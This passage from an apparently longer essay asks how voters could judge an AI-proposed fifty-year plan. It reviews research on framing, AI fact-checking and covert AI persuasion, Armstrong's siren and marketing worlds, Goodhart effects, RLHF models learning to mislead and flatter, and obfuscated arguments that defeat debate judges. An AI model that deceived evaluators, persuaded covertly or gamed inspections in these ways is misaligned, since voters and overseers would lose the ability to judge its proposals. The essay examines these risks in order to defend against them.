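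This is consistent with the consent-form trials, in which much longer forms often did no measurable harm. A consent form describes one treatment, and the reader can ignore paragraphs that don't interest her. Someone comparing hospitals has to weigh several options on several measures at once, and every extra measure makes that harder. The organisers should probably also show voters the plans that the AI rejected, but voters would then have to make the same kind of comparison.

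Asking voters how much they want to know won't settle how much a description of a future should include. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett write in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people can use only a few variables in a decision but often ask for more information. They describe a study in which Slovic asked professional horse-race handicappers to predict winners from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. The handicappers grew more confident as they received more information, but their predictions didn't improve.

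### Admitting a conflict of interest

If the company that built the AI would earn money from running the plan, the description should say so. But telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them with worse advice, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could look more closely.

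When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the students didn't know it, they suggested about $20. When the students did know it, the advisers suggested about $24. The students discounted the advice more once they knew, but not enough, so their own guesses still rose from about $17 to about $18. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

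Later experiments haven't always found this. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) used a different advice game and reported that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decline the conflict of interest, and many did when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. The referendum's organisers would do better to hire a describer with no stake in the plan than to print a warning about one who has a stake.

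A label that says an AI wrote the description probably wouldn't make readers more cautious either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or a human expert didn't change how persuasive they were, though most participants believed the labels.

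### Reading about a risk and meeting it

Russell's films avoid words, but people also treat risks differently when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half read the odds, while the others pressed buttons to sample outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

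One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64 percent of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled the outcomes.

The main reason is that small samples often miss the big loss. The students typically drew about 15 samples, or seven or so from each gamble, and someone who draws seven times from the risky one has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). Later studies have largely confirmed the gap between description and experience, though it is usually smaller. A review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) put it at roughly ten percentage points on average, and about twenty when one option was safe. The gap shrinks when people see samples that match the true odds, so much of it comes from missing information.

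If a plan carries a 2 percent chance of a month-long grid failure over the next fifty years, 49 out of 50 accurate films of that period will show no such failure. A voter who watched seven films would have an 87 percent chance of never seeing the grid fail. She would know what ordinary life under the plan feels like but could be badly wrong about its dangers. A written description can state the 2 percent, but readers tend to give small stated risks more weight than their probability warrants. Voters probably need both the films and the description, and may reach a different verdict from each.

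### Checking facts with an AI's help

Many voters would ask an AI whether the description is true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's fact-check help people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and trained checkers supplied the correct labels. Their AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. On its own, it labelled 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, while online participants working without it averaged 75.1 percent.

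The AI did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, so these were the sentences on which people had something to add. The researchers randomly divided participants into ten groups, one with no help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output:

| What participants saw | Correct on the 280 sentences | Correct where the AI's verdict was wrong |
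|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant drop |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | About 43% |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | No significant gain | About 46% |
| Verdict and confidence | No significant gain | About 53% |
| Two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant drop |

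The figures marked "about" are rough conversions from the researchers' regression results. The other three groups saw other combinations of the same parts, and none did significantly better than people who had no help.

Only the quotations, shown with the search results, produced a significant gain. They raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it and accepted its wrong verdicts, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong and offered a bonus for accurate answers.

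Combined accuracy was highest, at 91.3 percent, when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of people who had seen the quotations decided the other 280.

The benefit faded in a later round, when many participants had more practice. People without help got 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3 percent. The quotations no longer measurably improved accuracy, and the full fact-check with the AI's confidence lowered it to 70.0 percent. Practice wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Most voters in a single referendum would be more like the beginners.

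Over-reliance does little damage if the AI is nearly always right, and current models are much better than the one in this study. But if 40 million voters consult the same AI, its remaining errors will reach all of them. A majority vote corrects many of the mistakes people make independently, but it can't correct one that everyone copied from the same source. Jain and colleagues also used sentences that anyone could check against a web page. For a claim about care homes in year thirty, voters would have to rely on evidence such as past results from similar policies and the assumptions behind the forecast.

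### A describer who can persuade

The distortions described so far could occur even if the describer were only trying to inform. An AI trying to win approval would also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade people, mostly on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

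The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did, measured against the same kind of neutral chat.

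The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely.

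Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. This is worrying for a sixty-page description, which could contain many hundreds of claims. Even if all of them are accurate, a describer could gain votes just by adding facts that favour the plan.

These results come from people whom researchers paid to have a political conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two survey experiments, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The effects could be quite different in ordinary use. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They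 recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

The secret campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive measure detected a small effect. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and a single openly persuasive conversation afterward moved their support by 21 points.

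The secret campaign had few chances to work. Four in ten of the people it targeted never saw the subject mentioned, and the rest usually saw a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less keen to keep using it.

Voters in the referendum wouldn't have this protection, because they would be coming to the describer to learn about the plan. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to the voters' situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. The openly persuasive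 conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, so the favourable account had nearly half that effect without arguing openly. For the fifty-year plan, a shift of little more than half of the 21 points would turn 62 percent approval into a defeat.

### Remedies

An obvious remedy for a one-sided description is to have one describer write the case for the plan and another the case against, perhaps in a debate between two AIs. They should get equal space, since the side that can make more claims has an advantage whatever the merits. But if false claims persuade nearly as well as true ones, a dishonest describer with equal space has nearly as good a chance as an honest one, so somebody would also have to check the claims before publication. In the fact-checking study, people who saw two opposed fact-checks had the lowest accuracy of any group. That was a weak test, because the researchers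 hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and these participants had twice as much text to read as any other group.

Showing evidence without verdicts has better support, at least for beginners. The describer could report what happened in countries that closed rural railways and leave out its conclusion that the closures are worth it. It would still choose which countries to mention, so the organisers should let the plan's opponents add their own evidence.

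Delaying the vote may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held half a year after the last conversation with a persuasive AI would probably be much less affected by its persuasiveness. But voters would also have forgotten many of the facts by then, so someone would have to write them a short, neutral reminder.

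### When approval changes with the frame

No reminder is completely neutral, because every description has to put something first and call things by some name. Some frames are still better than others. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 150 people made two choices at once, the first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and the second between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those options give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When people saw the combined figures, they always chose the better pair.

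The combined version is better because it shows people something they care about and had missed, and the people who made the mistake would agree. Voters could make a similar mistake if they judged the plan's chapters on energy and care homes separately, so the description should also show the chapters' combined effect. For the same reason, "22 more will have died" is better than a running total.

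Suppose the organisers have made repairs like these and then test two accurate descriptions of the plan on random samples. One emphasises what people will gain, and the other what they will lose. Both groups of readers do equally well on the factual questions, but 62 percent of the first group approve the plan, compared with 47 percent of the second. The average is 54.5 percent, but that number means little because adding a third description would change it.

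A stricter rule would count the plan as approved only if it wins under every description in an agreed set:

min [A(D₁), A(D₂), …, A(Dₙ)] > 50%

Here A(D) is the share of readers who approve after reading description D. Opponents could block almost any plan by adding a frightening enough description. To prevent this, the set of descriptions would have to be limited to accurate texts whose readers do about equally well on the factual questions, and both sides would have to agree on it before seeing any results. The organisers should also test descriptions of life without the plan. People might reject that under some descriptions too, in which case it would have no better claim to approval than the plan.

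Before giving up on a verdict, the organisers could show a new sample of people both descriptions side by side, explain that they describe the same future, and ask for one answer. Some people will realise that one text made them overlook something, and their answers will be better for it. Others will see that the facts are identical and still not know what they want. If this second group is large enough to decide the result, more careful wording can't produce a reliable yes or no, because its members don't yet have a settled preference.

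## What happens when an AI searches for futures people will approve

The organisers of the referendum could check the description, teach the voters and test several wordings, but all of this would concern only the plan the AI proposed, and the AI considered other plans first. If it searched a billion plans for the one most likely to win, a 62 percent yes vote is only weak evidence that the plan is good, because such a wide search would also find plans that win votes for bad reasons.

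### An honest AI that chooses what to show

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Stuart Armstrong, 2014) begins with an evil AI under tight control. The AI designs future worlds, lets people inspect them, and supplies a way to bring about any world they approve. Its makers have forced it to do each step honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

People examine a world using their values, the places they look, the figures they use as summaries, and every clever test they can think of. Armstrong argues that all of these criteria together are much simpler than a whole future, so the AI can design a world that does well on everything people examine and put as much suffering as it can into the rest. Armstrong calls this a siren world. If inspectors of the fifty-year plan looked at incomes, schools and hospitals and visited a thousand random homes, the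 AI would make all of those excellent and put the misery in some new kind of institution that nobody had thought to inspect.

If the AI has to answer honestly, asking it whether the plan contains anything voters would object to should expose a crude siren world. But Armstrong also imagines a world that changes the inspector's judgment. It looks complicated and frightening at first, with a hint of something interesting. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand what a good life is, and every doubt becomes another reason to admire the world. By the end, he might no longer object to things he would have rejected at the start.

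Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the story. If an evil AI could design such a world, that world is a possible future, and a wide enough search for the highest score could find it without anybody intending harm.

### Marketing worlds

Siren worlds are probably rare because they must contain both misery and the means to hide it. Armstrong also worries about marketing worlds, which are futures optimised to look good under inspection rather than to be good. These may be terrible even though nobody deliberately hides anything in them, because the search gave no weight to anything the inspectors couldn't see.

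He compares two superintelligent AIs competing for the higher score on a scale they both know. One looks after people who are happy and free to do as they like. The other controls human-like puppets and can make them do anything or appear to feel anything. The puppets can spend all their time looking contented, while happy people also do other things, so the AI with the puppets should win. Similarly, a care home that spent all its time on its inspection results would probably score better than one that spent some of that time keeping its residents company.

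The inspection criteria include every check the organisers will use, including any they add later. If they start with summary statistics, then run an automated audit, and finally have people look at the plan, the AI will search for a plan that passes all three. Suppose 10,000 bad plans would pass the existing checks and a new audit catches 99 percent of them. A wide enough search can still find one of the other hundred. The audit makes bad plans rarer among those that pass, which helps if the search is small. It would help more if the AI couldn't predict it and had only one attempt, because an AI that can revise and resubmit rejected plans uses the audit to guide its search.

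### When searching helps

A simple model shows how much depends on the judges' mistakes. Let a plan's approval A be its true value V plus a judging error E:

A = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI draws 1,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest approval. On average, the winner has an approval of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, because the expected value of a plan with approval a is:

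expected V = a × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)) = a / 2

The winner's value is only half its approval, but that is still far above the average plan's value of 0. A perfect judge would have found a plan with a value of about 3.2. With a million plans, the winner's approval rises to 6.9 and its value to 3.4. In this version of the model, more searching always raises the winner's value, though it also widens the gap between approval and value.

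### When errors have heavy tails

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. A common example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The table gives the winner's expected true value for three kinds of error:

| Judging error | Best of 1,000 plans | Best of 1,000,000 plans |
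|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, standard deviation 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

If the errors in people's approval are normally distributed, a plan with very high approval is usually a good plan that people also overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the high approval usually comes from one huge error, so the plan is hardly better than one picked at random.

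Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They considered someone who accepts only options that score above a threshold, and keeps raising it. If the score's errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to that of an average option. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

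Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the ratings are reliable. In their main theorem, Kwa and colleagues showed that when scores have heavy tails, a model could get an arbitrarily high score while moving arbitrarily little from that behaviour and becoming no more useful.

It isn't clear that people's errors are like this. In the two scoring models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A share of the vote also can't exceed 100 percent, and a bounded score rules out the catastrophe in their theorem. But the optimistic result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think this is usually false. In one of their examples, judges rate very good and very bad options correctly and make mistakes only about middling ones, whose values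 lie between −1 and 1. Those mistakes average zero and have light tails. Even so, a high enough threshold selects almost nothing except overrated middling options, so the expected value can't rise above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but its assumptions lead to 1.)

### When the most appealing plans are bad

For voters, the worst case is a plan that is appealing because of the same features that make it bad. Suppose that in the earlier model with standard normal errors, one plan in 100,000 is of this kind, with a true value of −5 and an approval of 10. Ordinary plans almost never get approval that high, so a plan of this kind almost always wins when the search includes one.

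| Plans searched | Chance that a marketing plan wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | −2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

More searching helps up to a point and then does great harm. The harm can't be detected from approval, which keeps rising down the whole table.

A formula in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, covers any flaw and any number of candidates N. Let g be 1 if a plan has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let u be the share of all possible plans that score no higher than this one. The winner's chance of having the flaw differs from the flaw's overall frequency by:

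N × Cov(g, u^(N−1))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flawed plans tend to have larger values of u^(N−1). When N is large, u^(N−1) is close to zero except for plans at the very top, so the covariance depends almost entirely on those plans. Suppose a flaw affects about 5 percent of all plans but half of the best-scoring 0.1 percent. The best of 10 plans has the flaw about 5 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 has it about 33 percent of the time. The organisers could therefore examine hundreds of typical plans, find the flaw in few of them, and badly underestimate how often it would appear in the winner.

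### Does looking good get in the way of being good?

The marketing plans in the table are bad by assumption, and readers who discussed Armstrong's post questioned that assumption. One pointed out that even if the best-looking world isn't the best world, it needn't be worse than a random acceptable one. If the inspection criteria are our best estimate of what is good, the highest-scoring world should still be our best bet. This is true in the model with independent normal errors. Armstrong answered that resources are limited, so a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples, and effort spent on appearances is taken from other things.

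Another reader argued that the things people value tend to come together. An AI told to make a car fast, efficient and durable will also make it aerodynamic, because a car shaped like a brick wouldn't be efficient. Similarly, a society optimised for freedom, education and fair shares of wealth would probably have little crime. This reader accepted that a malicious AI could build a siren world but found marketing worlds implausible. Armstrong replied that an AI with enough control over people could separate the appearance from the reality. A search for approval would sacrifice real liberty wherever it made people look less free or less happy.

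Each argument is sound for some measures. Air resistance slows a car whatever anyone reports, but staff can raise a care home's satisfaction score by filling in the forms themselves. The organisers would be safer judging plans by outcomes that are hard to produce without the real benefit, such as how long residents live, though a very capable AI might find ways to fake those too.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

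Armstrong's remedies all involve searching less hard. One is satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. People would set a standard for an acceptable world, such as one they would call "really great", and the AI would choose at random among the worlds that meet it. Marketing worlds get the highest scores, but Armstrong expects merely acceptable worlds to be far more numerous.

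Choosing at random from the plans that reach a pass mark works well in the model with one marketing plan per 100,000. Suppose the pass mark is an approval of 3, which about 1.7 percent of plans reach. A random plan from this group has an expected value of 1.75 and about one chance in 1,700 of being a marketing plan. Its expected value is lower than that of the best of 1,000 plans, but the risk of choosing a marketing plan is also much lower and doesn't grow if the AI looks at more plans.

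With a pass mark of 6, only about one in 90,000 ordinary plans passes. Nearly half of the plans that pass are marketing plans, and the expected value falls to −0.7. Someone in the discussion called it counter-intuitive that a stricter standard makes a horrific result more likely. In the referendum, requiring 90 percent approval could therefore be more dangerous than requiring 60 percent if the AI can keep proposing plans until one passes.

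A reader called Lumifer suggested taking the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own idea of picking the best from a limited number. If plans arrive in random order, taking the first that passes is equivalent to choosing at random among all those that pass, and with a pass mark of 3 it takes only about 59 attempts. But an AI that can predict votes could search privately and propose the most appealing plan first, in which case the rule would offer no protection.

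Satisficing also fails if marketing worlds are common. One reader thought they might be, because an AI whose makers almost succeeded in giving it human values would build a future that is right in most of the ways people examine and badly wrong in some other way. There are many more ways to get human values slightly wrong than exactly right, so these futures could outnumber the good ones. If one plan in 100 were a marketing plan, a random plan that reached the pass mark of 3 would have a 37 percent chance of being one and an expected value of −0.8. Armstrong called this an "interesting thought" and offered no solution.

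### Searching fewer futures

Another remedy is to limit how many futures the AI considers. If it picked the best of 1,000 random worlds, it would be very unlikely to come across a marketing world. But Armstrong thinks it would also be very unlikely to find a good one, and guesses that it would have to consider at least a trillion worlds to do so.

Armstrong therefore suggests choosing among realistic futures. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which charities to support or which stocks to buy. These lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.5 million. He expects at least one of them to be acceptable, because the decisions matter, and none to be a marketing world, because there are so few. He adds the crucial condition that none of the decisions may involve switching on an AI that itself optimises for the inspectors' approval.

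Limiting the set to 33.5 million futures isn't enough to make it safe. If one in 100,000 were a marketing plan, the set would contain about 335 of them. To reduce the chance of it containing any to 1 percent, they would have to be rarer than about one in 3 billion. The protection has to come mainly from how the options arose. For example, a decision to keep a railway open leads to a future that nobody designed to impress voters. People should therefore write the 25 questions for the fifty-year plan themselves, since an AI could write questions that lead to futures it had already searched for.

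Even ordinary decisions may not be safe. One reader imagined that one of the 25 is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and that the money would let the company build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. This AI would exist only if inspectors approved the future containing it, so it would have a reason to make that future look good. It could cover the world with billboards carrying arguments and instructions for building a paperclip-making AI. An inspector who looked at a random street would read one and might be persuaded to build the AI, regardless of the decision about the shares. The story is far-fetched and requires the AI to foresee the inspection, but it shows that Armstrong's condition is hard to check, because someone would have to know which AIs each decision eventually leads to.

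When someone asked years later whether he still thought people should avoid optimising, Armstrong largely agreed that it is better to model carefully what we know about our values and where we are uncertain. He still thought some pressure against optimisation might be useful.

Christiano, whose 2012 proposal had partly inspired the post, objected that he saw no reason to make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. His own proposal used brute-force search only to find accurate descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to find good worlds. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, but an excellent evaluation process requires more or less solving the problem of specifying human values. This disagreement matters for the referendum because its evaluators are ordinary voters.

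### Models trained to win approval

Developers already run a smaller search for approval when they train a model on people's ratings, as Anthropic did with its early assistant. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. If people rate a convincing mistake highly, training can reward it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

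| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model made up more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier.

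In 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in this experiment's code. The reward model never saw the passage the questions were about, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. The question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to find the answer in more than 85 percent of cases. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

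Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, showing both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training for approval now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, the specialised version or the programming experiment, so those results are in doubt but not refuted. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

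Other work supports that weaker claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. In one test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, and that optimising for those scores increased such agreement, known as sycophancy. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. A similar penalty could work for the fifty-year plan, but only against flaws that somebody has already identified and can measure.

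The corrected experiment is encouraging for the approval test when judges can see the information they need. But Wen and colleagues' human judges had only three minutes with passages that take about 15 minutes to read. Voters would be in a worse position because they can't look up what happens in year thirty, so an AI searching for their approval could get it much more easily without finding a plan that is actually good.

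## Giving the judge help, or a later judge the decision

Voters can't check every part of a fifty-year plan, but an AI that didn't write the plan could look for its faults and report them to the voters. Alignment researchers call this kind of help amplified oversight. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of amplified oversight as making a person's feedback on one output of a superhuman AI as good as it would be if the person understood all the AI's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

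This is very close to the approval test, applied to one output instead of a whole future. Knowing all the AI's reasons takes the place of reading a full description. If the AI chose the plan partly because staff will fill in the care-home surveys themselves, the person would know that. But nobody expects a real person to reach this standard. The researchers want the feedback such a person would give, without having to teach anyone everything the AI knows.

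Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. A second AI could search it for flaws and point to a few suspicious lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they are a problem. Earlier studies they cite found that AI-written criticism helped people notice faults in summaries and bugs in code.

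### Debate and splitting a question

The criticism may be wrong too, so someone has to check it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two equally capable AIs debate in front of a human judge. Each AI tries to win by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose the description includes the claim that everyone who needs a care home in year thirty will get a place. The defending AI splits this into three smaller claims: 600,000 people will need a place, the country will have 620,000 places, and there will be enough staff. Its opponent attacks only the number of places. The defender splits that number into 400,000 places in existing homes and 220,000 in new ones. The opponent replies that 30,000 places in renovated homes appear in both figures. The voter now only has to compare two lists of homes. If the opponent is right, there will be 590,000 places for 600,000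 people, and the original claim is false.

This could greatly reduce how much the voter has to read. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, the argument has a million claims at the lowest level. The voter follows one path through it, reads sixty claims and checks one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate they must inspect, and concludes that very little inspection can be enough even for complex tasks. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

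The method works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to expose one. A dishonest debater might put the number of places at 620,000 when the argument is about waiting lists and at 560,000 when it is about costs. The voter, who follows only one of these arguments, wouldn't notice. Shah and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can wipe its opponent's memory of the current argument and ask for the figure again. If the two answers conflict, the opponent is penalized.

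Other methods split questions without a contest. In iterated amplification, a person combines an AI's answers to easier questions into an answer to a harder one. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI helpers on simpler tasks and use them to tackle harder ones. Somebody still has to find a good way to split the question. All these methods also rely on reasons that an AI can put into words, but an AI might choose a plan because of statistical patterns that have no short explanation.

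### Does debate help people?

Shah and colleagues cite two early experiments in which people debated questions about a text and the judges saw only short quotations from it. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment. In a later experiment, debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 took their place.

Two newer studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. These participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They could question the AIs, which had access to relevant sources.

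In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Each debating AI had three turns of up to 100 words. In both studies, people chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

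| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a majority vote in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

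Debate helped judges in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. This matters for the referendum because a describer with no opponent is a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when the adviser argued for it. Debate seems to protect people from this. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser.

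The gain in the newer study is probably smaller than it looks. The people who read a debate started ten points below those who had a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points ahead, which could be chance in groups of this size, and their accuracy of 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. Even judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were wrong a quarter of the time.

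Voting produced the highest accuracy. Discussing verdicts in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards. If this holds more widely, the organisers should let people read a debate and vote individually, and needn't pay for discussion groups. But the discussions lasted only 3 to 10 minutes, whereas a deliberative poll lasts a weekend.

AI judges would be cheaper than people, and Leike's scheme for simulating groups of citizens would need something like them. The evidence on how well they judge debates is mixed. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of different kinds of people, and after debates these judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy, better than the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and seemed to lower another's from 85.3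 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance.

They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, 16.5 percent of outnumbered judges who started out right abandoned the right answer, while only 8.6 percent of those who started out wrong adopted it. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. So a simulated citizens' group should probably not consist of copies of one model.

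None of these experiments used debaters that had trained against their judges. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which models that trained by debating mathematics became more accurate but also learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them. In another study, debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method did. The experiments with people therefore can't show how well voters would cope with debaters that had practised on millions of simulated voters.

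A debate can also reach the right answer and still mislead people. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol may secure a correct verdict on one claim without controlling how the debaters frame true evidence or what else they bring in. A debate about the number of care-home places could settle the number correctly but also include forty pages of moving stories about lonely pensioners, which would change the voter's opinion of the plan.

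### When nobody can find the flaw

In the care-home debate, the opponent knew where the mistake was. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting a false claim into 1,000 smaller claims that all look plausible, so that neither side can tell which one is false. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but still has to choose a smaller claim to challenge. If it picks at random, it has one chance in 1,000 of finding the flaw. If it misses, the judge examines a sound claim and sides with the dishonest debater.

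Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It first appeared in experiments, though no one had set out to produce it. One way to prevent it is to make debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can judge, but then the voter again has to read something like the 8 trillion words.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules instead. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false step. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. If the prover can't do this reliably, the estimator wins.

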